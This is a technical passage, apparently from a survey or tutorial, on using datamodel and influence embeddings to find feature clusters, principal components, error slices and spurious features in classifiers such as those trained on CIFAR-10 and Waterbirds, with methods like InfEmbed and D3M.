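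The result is encouraging, but the evidence is a set of pictures of selected clusters. CIFAR-10 has no subclass labels to score the clusters against. Ilyas and colleagues did not test whether the same clusters appear with a different set of models, or compare them with clusters from other embeddings, such as a network's penultimate-layer representations. Showing random members prevents anyone from picking the best images within a cluster, but the clusters themselves were still selected, and readers can't tell what the others look like.

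The ranking probably also favors small clusters. Each class has 1,000 test images, so clusters average ten images when k = 100, and a cluster of three near-identical photographs would rank very high. CIFAR-10 contains many near-duplicates. Ilyas and colleagues showed crowdworkers test images next to the training images with the largest datamodel weights. For about 10% of the test images, most reviewers judged that the image came from the same scene as a training image. Test images that share such a scene should have very similar vectors. A cluster of them is real, but it doesn't help much in identifying which general features a model relies on.

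### Kernel width and vector length

If σ is too large, all the similarities are close to 1 and the graph has no visible groups. In the toy example, σ² = 10 gives similarities of 0.998 within a pair and 0.95 across pairs, and the two eigenvalues that were 0.52 and 2.11 become 3.80 and 3.90. A little noise could then reverse their order. If σ is too small, the similarities are close to 0 and the graph splits into separate pieces, many of them single images. Von Luxburg notes that when there are more pieces than requested clusters, the algorithm returns pieces as clusters.

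A width that works for four images may fail for 1,000, because weak links add up. Suppose all vectors have length 1, each image belongs to a group of ten, and the cosine is 0.5 within a group and 0 otherwise. Scikit-learn's default width corresponds to σ² = 0.5, which gives similarities of 0.37 within a group and 0.14 otherwise. An image's links then total 3.3 to its nine group members and 134 to the 990 unrelated images. With σ² = 0.1, the similarities are only 0.0067 and 0.000045, but the totals are 0.061 and 0.045, so the links within the group now total more than the rest. The share of each image's total link weight that goes to its nearest neighbors is therefore a better guide than the similarities themselves.

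One rule of thumb in von Luxburg's tutorial sets σ to roughly the average distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbor, with this k about log(n) + 1, or 8 for 1,000 images. She calls such rules ad hoc. Her first choice is to keep only the links between near neighbors, which removes the many weak links. She also prefers a normalized Laplacian, which corrects for differences in total link weight between nodes and is the default in scikit-learn. The correction would change nothing in the toy example, because all four nodes have the same total.

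Vector length affects the clustering because the RBF kernel depends on the distance between vectors, not the angle. We can extend the toy example with two test images, e, with a fifth of a's weights, and f, a leaf image with a fifth of c's weights. Image e depends on the web images in the same proportions as a does, but at σ² = 0.25 its similarity is 0.45 to a and 0.92 to f. The clustering would tend to group e with f because both vectors are short. A warning sign is that clusters differ in average vector length while images within a cluster have different top training images.

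Dividing each vector by its length fixes this, because e and a then coincide. It also lengthens vectors that are close to zero, including those that are mostly noise, so it makes sense to set the shortest ones aside first. Ilyas and colleagues normalized their vectors for a different analysis, but they don't mention normalization or a kernel width when describing the clustering. These choices could matter a lot. If the vectors had a length of about 0.2, even orthogonal ones would have a similarity of 0.92 at scikit-learn's default width.

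### How many clusters, and of which images

A common way to choose k is to list the eigenvalues in increasing order and look for a large jump. In the toy example they are 0, 0.52, 2.11 and 2.11, and the jump from 0.52 to 2.11 suggests two clusters. Von Luxburg finds that this works when the groups are well separated but gives ambiguous answers when they overlap, as groups of horse photographs are likely to.

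K-means returns k clusters whether or not the data contain k groups. By default, scikit-learn also uses as many eigenvectors as clusters, so a larger k brings in more eigenvectors. According to *On the Consistency of Spectral Clustering under Generalized Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026), the classical method can be too sensitive to weak directions that mostly carry noise. If a class has 20 real groups and k is 100, many of the 100 coordinates may be mostly noise. Some clusters will then be arbitrary fragments of larger groups, and these tend to change when k-means starts from different random centers. If k is too small, a single cluster contains images that depend on quite different training data.

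Ilyas and colleagues clustered images within a class, which keeps the class label from dominating the result. An image's largest positive weights mostly come from its own class, so clustering all of CIFAR-10 together might do little more than recover the ten classes. However, clustering within a class cannot show that one feature affects several classes.

Clustering across classes may not reveal a shared feature either. In Waterbirds, a landbird on land and a waterbird on land share a background that affects the model's predictions, but the same training images should move their margins in opposite directions, so the RBF kernel gives the two a low similarity. One workaround is to cluster each class separately and then compare the training images that influence each cluster.

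### Checking the clusters

The first check is whether the clusters stay similar when the vectors are estimated again. Anyone can do this for CIFAR-10 with *datamodels data* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022), a public release of the training subsets, margins and fitted weights for every α. They can split the 750,000 models at α = 20% into two halves, fit the vectors separately on each, cluster both versions of the same test images with the same settings, and measure how well the two clusterings agree. Vectors fitted on half the models are noisier than vectors fitted on all of them, so the measured agreement will be somewhat too low. Rerunning k-means on one set of vectors with different random seeds shows how much of the disagreement comes from the clustering itself.

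The usual measure of agreement between two clusterings is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which *On Learning the Structure of Clusters in Graphs* (2022) defines. The unadjusted Rand index is the share of image pairs that are together in both clusterings or apart in both. It is almost useless for 100 clusters of ten images, because two random clusterings would agree on about 98% of pairs. The ARI corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so it averages 0 for random clusterings and is 1 for identical ones.

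Clusters that agree between halves are stable but may still be meaningless, so the second check scores them against known subclasses. CIFAR-100, a related dataset, has 20 broad classes that each contain five narrow ones. One could train models on only the broad labels and see whether clusters within a broad class recover the narrow ones. A high ARI would be good evidence for the method, but a low one would be harder to interpret because the models might really group the images by background or pose. Waterbirds is less ambiguous because there is good reason to expect models to use the background.

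*Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) ran this second check on Waterbirds, but with gradients instead of attribution vectors. The researchers extracted features from the images with a pre-trained ResNet-50, trained a logistic regression on the features, and represented each image by the gradient of its loss. They then clustered the images within each class and computed the ARI between the clusters and the true groups. DBSCAN, in the table, is an algorithm that groups points in dense regions.

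| Clustering method | ARI with image features | ARI with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, k = 2 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| DBSCAN, Euclidean distance | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| DBSCAN, centered cosine distance | 0.04 | 0.75 |

The improvement is large, but part of it may come from the model's mistakes. For logistic regression, the gradient is the image's feature vector, with one extra entry, multiplied by the prediction error. The gradients therefore shrink towards zero for correctly classified images, whatever their background, but not for misclassified ones. In Waterbirds the errors are concentrated in the two small groups, so error alone partly separates them. These scores may not carry over to groups that a model classifies equally well for different reasons, such as spiders on webs and spiders on leaves.

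Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) used attribution vectors, computed with TRAK, in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*. They argue that the subpopulations worth finding are "data-isolated", meaning that predictions on them depend on different training examples from predictions on the rest. They split each class in two along the direction in which its vectors vary most, rather than using spectral clustering. They then removed the training examples that most hurt the worse-performing groups, and retrained. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst true group rose from 57.9% to 81.0%, compared with 87.2% when the method had the true groups of the validation images. On a task of judging age from photographs of faces, the inferred groups did as well as the true ones (76.0% and 75.6%). This is good evidence that attribution vectors contain useful group information, but it tests the groups themselves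 only indirectly, because removing the right training examples may not require assigning every image to the right group.

Two other papers clustered training examples and examined the clusters' effects. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) used k-means to group examples by their gradients. The most important of these groups of 64 contained only examples with positive individual effects, while the most important random groups of that size were split about evenly between positive and negative. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) divided sets of training examples into clusters with similar estimated effects on the model's parameters, then gave each cluster its own weight to predict the effect of removing the whole set. This predicted changes in test loss better than adding up individual influences, although the predictions were compared with the solution of a substitute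 objective, not a retrained model. Training examples in the same cluster can thus have similar effects, but neither result directly tests clusters of test images like those from CIFAR-10.

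## Finding shared directions with principal components, and testing them by retraining

Spectral clustering puts every image in exactly one group, but an image can have several features. A photograph of a spider may show a web and also be a close-up, and models may rely on both. A small number of clusters can miss one of these features, while a large number gives each combination its own cluster without showing that close-up and distant photographs of webs have a feature in common. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead gives each image a position along several directions, so the same image can count as a web photograph along one and as a close-up along another.

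### From vectors to directions

A training direction is a weighted combination of training examples, written as a vector v with one coordinate per training example. An image's position along v is the dot product of v and the image's embedding. In PCA, the first principal component is the vector of length 1 along which the images' positions vary most. PCA chooses each later component the same way, from the vectors orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

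Ilyas and colleagues applied PCA to their CIFAR-10 embeddings with α = 0.5:

1. Divide each embedding by its length, so that images with large weights do not dominate.
2. Run PCA on the embeddings of the 50,000 training images.
3. Compute the position of every training and test image along each component.
4. Look at the images with the highest positions and at those with the lowest.

A variant of the earlier toy example has two features, background and distance. The four weight vectors have equal lengths, so we can skip the first step.

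| Test image | z1 (web, close) | z2 (web, distant) | z3 (leaf, close) | z4 (leaf, distant) | Position on first component | Position on second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, close | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Web, distant | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Leaf, close | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Leaf, distant | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The first component is (½, ½, −½, −½), which separates webs from leaves and explains 80% of the variance. The second, (½, −½, ½, −½), separates close-ups from distant shots and explains the other 20%. Spectral clustering with two clusters would separate webs from leaves but miss the split between close-ups and distant shots.

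The components match the features this closely only because the background matters more than the distance. If both mattered equally, any rotated pair of directions would explain just as much variance, and the first component could run from close-up webs to distant leaves. A component can therefore mix several real features.

A test example's position along a direction v also predicts how its margin will change if the model is retrained with different sampling probabilities. Shah and colleagues start from random subsets that include each training example with probability ½, then change the probability for example i to (1 + vᵢ)/2. If the linear datamodel is exact, the test example's expected margin changes by half the dot product of v and its datamodel weights. In the toy example, using the first component as v raises the probability to 0.75 for the web images and lowers it to 0.25 for the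 leaf images. The margin then rises by 0.2 on test images with webs and falls by 0.2 on those with leaves.

### Two ends and the feature tradeoff

Ilyas and colleagues found that the images at one end of a component look alike, for example in pose and color composition. The training and test images shared the same feature, although only the training images had determined the components. Images at opposite ends either had different labels and the same feature, or had the same label and differed in the feature.

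The researchers suggest that such a component reflects a feature tradeoff, where the same combination of training images helps one group and hurts the other. Both patterns could plausibly occur in Waterbirds. Training photographs of landbirds on land should worsen performance on waterbirds on land, which have the same background but a different label. They may also worsen performance on landbirds on water, which have the same label, by making models rely more on the background.

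Images can be at opposite ends of a component without a tradeoff between them. In the toy example, the leaf images are at the negative end of the first component, but no weight in the table is negative, and the training images with webs even help the leaf images slightly. The leaf images are at that end because they depend more on other training images. Establishing a tradeoff requires showing that removing the training images that one end depends on improves the margin at the other end.

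### Removing a component's training images

Ilyas and colleagues ran this test on three components drawn at random from the first 50. For each component, they removed the training images with the largest positive coordinates, retrained 20 times, and measured the average change in margin on three sets of test images: the 100 with the highest positions along the component, the 100 with the lowest, and the whole test set. They did the same with the training images that had the most negative coordinates, and varied how many images they removed.

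| Training images removed | 100 highest test images | 100 lowest test images | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive coordinates | Margin falls | Margin rises | Almost no change |
| Most negative coordinates | Margin rises | Margin falls | Almost no change |

The effects grew as more images were removed, and the datamodels predicted their sizes accurately. A general shortage of training data cannot explain this pattern, because it would not raise the margin at the opposite end. The tradeoff is therefore real for these three components. Noise in the original vectors can't explain the result either, because the retrained models were not used to fit those vectors.

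Repeated retraining matters because differences between runs can easily hide the effect of removing data. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise often dominates the estimated effects of single training examples, and that random initialization contributes more of this noise than the order and grouping of the data. Removing a whole set of images gives a larger effect to measure. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* notes that all targets share each training run, so their noise is correlated. This limits how much averaging over 100 test images reduces the noise. If the correlation between any two of the images is 0.2, averaging reduces the standard deviation to 46% of its value for a single image, compared with 10% if the noise were independent. Averaging over 20 runs as well reduces it to about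 10%.

The flat average over the whole test set is limited evidence for Ilyas and colleagues' view that different components have roughly separate effects on predictions. Since 100 images are 1% of the test set, changing all their margins by 1.0 would move the overall average by only 0.01, and gains and losses elsewhere could cancel. A more direct test would remove the images behind one component and measure the margins at the ends of another.

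Three components are also a small sample. If only half of the first 50 could pass this test, three chosen at random would still all pass about 12% of the time. The main text of the paper describes the effect as a change in accuracy, but the experiment measured margins, and a margin can fall from 6 to 5 without changing the classification.

### Whether the name is right

Retraining shows that models depend on the removed images, but it doesn't show whether someone has named the group correctly. Photographs that a person calls "spiders on webs" might also share dark backgrounds. Comparing the group with random photographs from the same class, as Shah and colleagues do in their analysis of learning algorithms, at least prevents people from naming the group after a feature that most spider photographs have.

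A stronger test is to choose which training examples to remove by whether they fit the direction's name, rather than by their coordinates. One could remove photographs with webs, including those with small coordinates, and separately remove the same number of dark photographs without webs. If the name is right, removing the photographs with webs should affect the group much more.

*Patterning* (2026) describes a similar test on small language models, using PCA on susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to changes in the data. One end of the second component matched a rough definition of induction patterns, which are repeated sequences where a model can predict the next token by copying what followed last time. When the training data contained no induction patterns, the structure that the component represents did not develop. This is better evidence for the component's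 name than removing the examples with the largest coordinates, because the name determined what to remove. A later section describes a third option, which is to add the feature to test images and see whether predictions change.

### Ten components or five hundred

Ilyas and colleagues also ran PCA on the penultimate-layer representations of a ResNet-18. These are the 512 activations just before the network's output layer. The first ten components explained 90% of the variance according to the paper's text, or 95% according to a figure caption. For datamodel embeddings, the first 500 components explained only half of the variance.

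The researchers conclude that datamodel embeddings seem to be much richer than a classifier's representations. One of them, Aleksander Mądry, writes in slides for the talk *Datamodels: Predicting Predictions with Training Data* that PCA finds far more "non-trivial" directions in the embeddings. The images partly support this. After the tenth component of the penultimate-layer representation, the images at each end looked less coherent, and training and test images no longer matched well. The 76th component of the datamodel embeddings still showed a clear feature shared by training and test images.

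The number is probably low for the penultimate layer because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. A network can separate them with about ten directions in that layer, so training may remove much of the other variation. The layer can also have at most 512 components, whereas a datamodel embedding has 50,000 coordinates.

The high number for datamodels is harder to interpret. A common measure of effective dimension is the participation ratio, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, define as

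(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along component i. If D components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is D. In the toy example, with shares of 80% and 20%, it is 1/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5.

The effective dimension can be high without many shared features. If every training image depended only on one near-duplicate of its own, all 50,000 vectors would be orthogonal and the effective dimension would be almost 50,000, but no direction would describe a feature common to many images. CIFAR-10 has enough near-duplicates that this could partly explain the high effective dimension.

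### How much could be noise

Estimation noise can also raise the effective dimension, and in this comparison it affects only the datamodel weights, which are estimated from a limited number of noisy training runs. Penultimate-layer activations come directly from a trained network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which studies token representations in language models, explains that such noise adds roughly the same variance in every direction and so pushes the participation ratio towards the number of coordinates. The amount of noise can also differ greatly between the things being compared, and in that paper the variance behind it varied by a factor of 700 between training seeds.

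Suppose that real effects lie in only 50 directions and make up 49.5% of the measured variance, while noise spreads the other 50.5% evenly over all 50,000 directions, about 0.001% in each. The first 50 components then carry slightly more than 49.5% of the variance, and the next 450 add less than half a percentage point. It therefore takes about 500 components to reach half of the variance, although only 50 reflect real effects. A graph of the cumulative variance would bend sharply after the 50th component, but the bend would be less obvious if the real effects differed in size.

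A rough calculation suggests that this much noise is possible. Because of training noise, even a perfect predictor of the median CIFAR-10 target would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with single training runs, according to the formula from *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. Datamodels estimated from 100,000 models reached 0.320, two-thirds of that limit. If the two figures are comparable and the true relationship is linear, the cosine between an estimated vector and the exact one is also about two-thirds. About 55% of the estimated vector's squared length would then come from its component perpendicular to the exact vector.

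That estimate of the noise is probably too high. The L1 penalty removes some real weights, which lowers the cosine without adding noise, and any nonlinearity lowers the correlation. The PCA vectors also came from somewhat more models, about 150,000 for each training image after excluding the half that had trained on it. Still, the noise could well be large enough to affect the count of 500.

Evenly spread noise could not produce the large components themselves, however. *Optimal principal component Analysis of STEM XEDS spectrum images* (2019), a paper on electron microscopy, cites a condition for PCA to recover a real component:

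m/n ≥ (σ²/λ*)²

Here m is the number of samples, n the number of coordinates, σ² the noise variance in each direction and λ* the component's true variance. With 50,000 images and 50,000 coordinates, λ* has to be at least σ², which is about 0.001% of the total in the example above. Pure noise components would carry at most about four times that. The first 500 components of the datamodel embeddings carry 0.1% each on average, so many must be far above this level. Noise of this kind would mainly reduce the share of variance that the real components appear to carry.

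Correlated noise is more of a problem, because it can produce large components. The vectors for similar photographs, such as those of dogs, share errors because they come from one pool of models. In ordinary least squares, if the training noise in two margins has a correlation of 0.3, the errors in the two weight vectors have a cosine of about 0.3. Over thousands of dog photographs, those shared errors could add up to a component. The training and test images at its ends might even look coherent, because similar photographs tend to have correlated noise, but the training images with the largest coordinates in the component itself would look arbitrary. The retraining test is therefore much better evidence than the pictures, but it covered only three of the first 50 components.

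### Checking whether components recur

A component that reflects real effects should also appear in vectors from a separate set of models, while one that consists of noise should not. To check this:

1. Divide the models into two halves, and fit the vectors separately on each, including the choice of λ.
2. Run PCA on the vectors from the first half.
3. For each component, compute every image's position in both halves and subtract the average position in each half.
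4. Multiply each image's two positions, and average the products over all images.

The average product estimates the variance that the two halves share. Errors in the two halves are independent, so the average product should be close to zero for a component made of noise, even when errors are correlated between images within a half. If a component has a variance of 0.04 in the first half and a shared variance of 0.01, about three-quarters of its apparent variance is noise. The public data from the previous section are enough to run this check on CIFAR-10 without new training.

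The method comes from neuroscience, where it is called cross-validated PCA. *Unveiling the intrinsic dynamics of biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) sets out the mathematics for two repetitions of one experiment. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* describes how researchers used it on recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that saw 2,800 natural images at least twice. They found a linear dimension of about 1,000, and the repeated recordings showed that this dimensionality reflected responses to the images. The same may be true of datamodel embeddings.

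Chun and colleagues show how to correct the participation ratio itself using two measurements of the same matrix. The remaining bias from noise shrinks as the number of rows and columns grows, whereas averaging many measurements reduces it only slowly. For datamodels, the two measurements would be the vectors from the two halves.

The closest published check is on Waterbirds, where Shah and colleagues compared vectors from 5,000 models with vectors from 50,000. The first ten components from either set explained similar amounts of variance in the other. This is good evidence for those ten, but noise is least likely to affect them, so the result is weak evidence about the hundredth or five-hundredth component.

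Matching components one by one between the halves can be too pessimistic. Two real components with nearly equal variance may mix differently in each half, but the pair as a whole still has high shared variance. Components can also recur without being useful, because the L1 penalty distorts both halves in the same way and near-duplicate images have similar vectors whichever models one uses. So it makes sense to count how many images have a large position along each recurring component, since a feature that matters for a whole subpopulation should involve more than a handful of copies.

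## Finding error groups and spurious features

Clusters and components describe all the features that models rely on, including harmless ones. Someone debugging a classifier usually wants only to find the groups of test examples on which it does badly, and the feature that causes the errors. Researchers call such a group a slice, and the search for these groups slice discovery.

A slice can have low accuracy without being useful. The set of all misclassified images, for example, has an accuracy of zero but may mix unrelated problems. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore also require that the errors in a slice have the same cause, meaning that the same training examples affect them in the same way. Their method, InfEmbed, groups test examples by a compressed influence vector.

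### Compressing the influence vector

For a training example z′ and a test example z, the classical influence function is

I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L is the gradient of an example's loss, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Up to a constant factor, this estimates how much the loss on z would rise after retraining without z′, so a positive value means that z′ helps. The vector E(z) lists the influences of all the training examples on z. It has one coordinate per training example, like a datamodel embedding, but it describes a single trained model and concerns the loss instead of the margin.

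The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so inverting it directly is infeasible for most networks. Wang and colleagues use the approximation H⁻¹ ≈ Mλ⁻¹Mᵀ. The columns of M are approximate eigenvectors of H with large eigenvalues, and λ is a diagonal matrix of those eigenvalues. To find them, the researchers run 500 steps of the Arnoldi iteration, which only needs products of H with vectors, and keep 100 eigenvectors. This leaves out the directions with small eigenvalues, even though the exact inverse gives those the most weight. Splitting λ⁻¹ evenly between the two examples gives the influence embedding:

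μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z)

The approximate influence of z′ on z is then the dot product μ(z′) · μ(z), and each test example needs only 100 numbers.

Two test examples z and w with similar influence embeddings also have similar influence vectors. The influences of training example z′ₙ on them differ by μ(z′ₙ) · (μ(z) − μ(w)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. Squaring and adding up over the training set gives

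‖E(z) − E(w)‖² ≤ C ‖μ(z) − μ(w)‖², with C = Σₙ ‖μ(z′ₙ)‖²

where E now contains the approximate influences. C is the same for every pair, so tight clusters of μ are also tight clusters of E. The converse can fail, because two distant embeddings have nearly the same influence vector if no training example lies along the direction in which they differ. The exact distance is in fact available for the price of one gradient per training example. If U is the matrix whose rows are the vectors μ(z′ₙ), then E(z) = Uμ(z), and the squared distance depends only on the 100-by-100 matrix UᵀU.

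InfEmbed runs k-means on the embeddings and rescales the cluster centers at each iteration, which may reduce the effect of outliers. A recursive variant avoids having to choose the number of clusters. The user sets a maximum accuracy and a minimum size, and the search starts with the whole test set:

1. If the current group is large enough and its accuracy is low enough, return it as a slice.
2. If it is too small, discard it.
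3. Otherwise, split it with k-means into a few clusters (three in the experiments) and repeat the procedure on each.

### Why the errors end up together

The algorithm never receives a list of errors, but the gradients contain that information. This is easiest to see if we use only the gradients of the last layer. Let x be an example's penultimate-layer representation, p the vector of predicted probabilities, and y the label as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class c is p_c − y_c. The weight that connects coordinate j of x to that logit therefore has the gradient (p_c − y_c)x_j. Multiplying the gradients of two examples entry by entry and adding up gives

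∇L(z) · ∇L(z′) = Σ_c Σ_j (p_c − y_c)(p′_c − y′_c) x_j x′_j = [(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′]

This leaves out the rescaling by the Hessian. Two examples are similar if the model represents them similarly and makes the same kind of mistake on them.

For example, a model might classify birds as landbirds or waterbirds. If it gives a landbird a 10% probability of being a landbird, y − p is (0.9, −0.9). For two such errors, the product in the first bracket is 1.62. If it gives a waterbird a 10% probability of being a waterbird, y − p is (−0.9, 0.9), and the product with either landbird error is −1.62. For a landbird classified correctly with 99% confidence, y − p is (0.01, −0.01), a vector 90 times shorter.

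Confidently correct examples therefore have embeddings near zero, whatever the reason for the prediction. This helps isolate errors, but it hides any shortcut that gives the right answer. If a model correctly classifies spiders on webs and spiders on leaves, InfEmbed will probably put both in the same cluster near the origin.

The same is true when the gradients come from all layers. If p is now the probability of the correct class, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) times the gradient of log(p/(1 − p)), the output that TRAK uses. So an influence embedding is a margin-based vector that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. Dividing each embedding by its length would undo the shrinking and could separate the webs from the leaves, but errors would no longer stand out.

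### Tests with planted errors

The benchmark dcbench has 1,235 models with known slices. Its makers created the slices by removing most training examples of one kind, adding a spurious correlation, or corrupting labels. Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino, the best earlier method on this benchmark. Domino groups examples using their labels, the model's predictions, and embeddings from a separate model trained on images and text. The score is precision at 10, the share of a discovered slice's ten top-ranked examples that belong to the known slice.

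| Data | Method | Rare examples | Spurious correlation | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Natural images | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Medical images | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Medical images | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Brain recordings (EEG) | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Brain recordings (EEG) | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

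InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine comparisons, although its advantage on spurious correlations was only 0.02 for medical images.

The results on SpotCheck, a set of synthetic images in which a model has to detect a square, are more mixed. InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, the best earlier method, and 64% for Domino. But its false discovery rate was 15%, about twice PlaneSpot's 7%. Replacing k-means with DBSCAN or spectral clustering changed the share found only slightly, to 92% and 89% respectively, so the representation seems to matter more here than the clustering algorithm.

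Two newer evaluations include Domino but not InfEmbed. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that links each image to its nearest neighbors in a pre-trained model's embedding space, then chooses a set of images with high loss and many links between them. On dcbench, the method had a precision at 10 of 47% for spurious correlations, compared with 36% for Domino and 32% for Spotlight, which looks for dense regions of high loss. It did worse on spurious correlations than on rare examples and noisy labels, where it scored about 61% on both.

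Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, also measured precision over the whole slice, not just its top ten examples, as the share that belongs to the true group. On Waterbirds with an ordinary network, Domino's matched slices had a precision of 0.53 over the top ten but only 0.05 over the whole slice, so someone who looked only at the top ten would badly misjudge them. K-means on the network's embeddings scored 0.05 on both measures, probably because those embeddings have no explicit information about errors.

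On Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues' method scored 0.83 on the first measure and 0.76 on the second. It clusters only misclassified examples, which helps on the second measure. It also requires a model that first predicts human-defined concepts and then computes the label from them. In the Waterbirds test, these concepts already included the background, which is the spurious feature.

No benchmark fully settles which method is best. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that a discovered slice may cover half of a known one or merge two of them, which makes it hard to measure how many known slices a method finds. Yu and colleagues object that scores based on known slices don't count real failures that nobody has labelled. They propose instead measuring how densely a slice's members link to one another. This measure mostly ranks methods in the same order as precision, but for spurious correlations it reverses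 precision's order by ranking Spotlight above Domino.

In medical imaging, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a test with two planted artifacts. Subgroup discovery separated every combination of the two and exposed larger accuracy gaps than analyzing one artifact at a time. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), which used no planted artifacts, reports subgroups of chest X-rays and skin photographs with accuracy below 60%, while most subgroups were around 90%. The skin groups matched visual features such as lesion color and area, but the X-ray groups did not match the patients' sex, age or ethnicity.

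These gaps were larger than those between groups defined by patient records. But the worst of many small groups tends to look worse than the worst of a few large ones, even if the grouping is random, so it's important to measure a discovered group's accuracy on new images. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the groups may mean little to a clinician.

### Errors that nobody planted

Wang and colleagues also ran the recursive search on a ResNet-18 with 69% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They searched for slices of at least 25 images with at most 40% accuracy and found 25, containing 954 images in total. To explain a slice, they add up its members' influence embeddings and find the examples with the most negative dot product with that sum. They call these examples the slice's opponents. For a slice of sidewinders that the model often labels horned vipers,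 the opponents were photographs of horned vipers. Another slice combined vine snakes and analog clocks, and its opponents all contained a clock hand, which looks a bit like a thin snake.

An ordinary table of errors by class would not have linked snakes to clocks. But for this dataset, the researchers used an approximation and looked for opponents among the test images. Models don't train on test images, so the photographs with clock hands cannot themselves have caused the errors.

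On AG News, a set of news stories in four categories, a language model with 93% accuracy made 475 errors on 7,600 test stories. Nine slices with at most 10% accuracy contained 92% of these errors. One slice consisted of 45 business stories that the model classified as world news, perhaps because they named countries. Another contained mostly technology stories that the model classified as business. One of these was a report on Intel's earnings, whose official label may be wrong. But four categories allow only 12 kinds of error, so sorting the errors by label and prediction would produce similar groups.

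A third study planted a spurious feature in a task that sorted X-rays into five age groups. The researchers added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image of the mid-puberty group, but to no test images. For each of the three artifacts, the worst slice consisted of mid-puberty images, and about 80% of its opponents were training images with the artifact. This doesn't establish that the artifact caused the errors, because every mid-puberty training image had it, and the opponents could have something else about that age group in common. But training images usually help test images of the same class, so the harm these did is some evidence that the artifact was responsible. Adding the artifact to only half of the group's training images would be a better test.

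### When there are no group labels

D3M, the method that removes harmful training examples and retrains, normally uses group labels for the validation images. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (2024), replace these labels in a variant called Auto-D3M, which works on one class at a time:

1. Compute a TRAK vector τ(z) for every validation image z in the class and stack the vectors into a matrix.
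2. Find the matrix's first principal component.
3. Compute each image's position along the component, and divide the images into two groups at a cut-off that puts 35% of them in the worse-performing group.
4. Treat the groups as if they were real labels, and average the vectors in each group g to get τ(g).
5. Score each training example i by Aᵢ = Σ_g exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g exp(ℓ_g), where ℓ_g is the average loss on group g, so that groups with a high loss count for more.
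6. Remove the training examples with negative scores and retrain.

Jain and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a known spurious feature. Two use photographs of celebrities' faces, where sex predicts the label "young" or "blond". The third is Waterbirds. In the fourth, MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words predict a contradiction. The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst true group.

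| Group labels | Method | Age | Blond hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard training | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| None | Auto-D3M | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Validation only | Retraining with more weight on initial errors (JTT) | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| Validation only | Refitting the last layer on balanced data (DFR) | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
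| Validation only | D3M | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Training and validation | Batches with equal group shares | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| Training and validation | Equal-sized groups by removing data | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Training and validation | Minimizing the worst group's loss (GroupDRO) | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

Auto-D3M beats standard training by 8 to 38 percentage points and sometimes beats methods that use all the labels. However, these results don't show that the first component always reveals the spurious feature. For MultiNLI, the researchers looked through the components and picked one that separated sentences with and without negation, which requires knowing what to look for.

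The 35% cut-off is also a guess, and how well it works depends on the validation set. In the Waterbirds training set, 5% of waterbirds are on land. If the validation set had the same proportions, a group of 35% would consist mostly of other images even if the component sorted the images perfectly. The actual validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set.

The removed training examples can also reveal labeling errors. In the age task, groups such as "young" people with gray hair had very negative scores, and many of these images were mislabeled. Jain and colleagues then removed the five worst such groups as a whole, instead of choosing individual images by score. Accuracy on the worst true group rose from 56.7% to 68.4%, over half of the improvement from D3M itself. A useful control would be to remove the same number of other images from the overrepresented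 groups, because making group sizes more equal can help on its own.

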